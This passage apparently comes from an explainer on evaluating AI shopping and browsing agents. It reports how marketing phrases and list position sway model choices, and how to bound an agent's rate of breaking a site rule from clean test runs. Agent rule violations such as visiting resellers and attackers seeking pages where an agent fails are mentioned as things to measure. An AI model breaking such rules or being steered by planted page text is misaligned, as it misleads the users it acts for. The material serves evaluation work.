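| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product's text says that 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

When prices are equal, the best-seller claim and the neutral sentence look equally powerful, although the claim is worth about six times as much. The stock warning seems more powerful than the sentence about buyers who keep the product, but the warning is worth far less.

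Position can also produce a false result. If two products each come first half the time, an agent that always picks the first one will choose each product in 50% of trials and look indifferent between them. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product about 97% of the time, and Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons between models. A tester can detect the problem by looking at the results for each position separately.

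The extra price also depends on how sensitive a model is to price in general. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than twice the price of the alternative. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so it seems unusually insensitive to price and not necessarily easy to persuade.

The same method showed what influenced the choices of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, so there is no reasoning to read. An expert recommendation was worth 1.5% for Jev and 19.8% for GPT-4o. Supplying the product descriptions as structured data instead of ordinary text raised the value of the best-seller claim for Jev from 2.0% to 10.8%, so a result from one harness may not hold in another.

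The team ran 113,472 trials on the seven text models in its main dataset. But these trials covered only six pairs of products in each of two categories, so they are much weaker evidence about other products than the total suggests. The models also saw the products in a prompt rather than on a live site. Most of the models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond quite differently. An experiment also tests only the features that someone thought to vary. If the agent went to the reseller because of a phrase in the cookie banner, the researcher's test of link positions would not reveal that.

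### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose the agent completes 1,000 test runs without once breaking the rule on official sites. If each run has the same probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

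The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

An agent with no violations in 1,000 runs could still have a true violation rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a company that used the agent 100,000 times could expect about 300 violations. The 90 runs without an unsafe proposal in Santos-Grueiro's study would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%, even if all five models had behaved alike.

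The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every violation. A log of page addresses can reveal every visit to a reseller, but reviewers may miss a price copied from the wrong line. If they catch only half the violations, 1,000 apparently clean runs give a bound of about 0.6%.

Independence is harder to achieve. If the 1,000 runs consist of 50 visits to each of 20 museum websites, and the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the site, repeat visits add little. The researcher then has closer to 20 observations than 1,000. Even with no violations on those 20 sites, the agent could still break the rule on about 14% of similar sites.

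Even that figure applies only to sites like the ones she tested. If she chose the 20 museums at random from a longer list, the bound covers the rest of that list, but not theatres or a museum that redesigns its ticket page next month. It also doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker would look for a page on which the agent fails rather than choose one at random.

A new model also voids the bound, because the 1,000 runs measured a policy that is no longer in use. The same applies to a new system prompt or a different way of shortening the history. The old runs might still be relevant if the change was small, but Gemini's switch from the bottom row to the top came with what looked like a routine update. The researcher would have to rerun her tests on the new version before claiming any bound for it.
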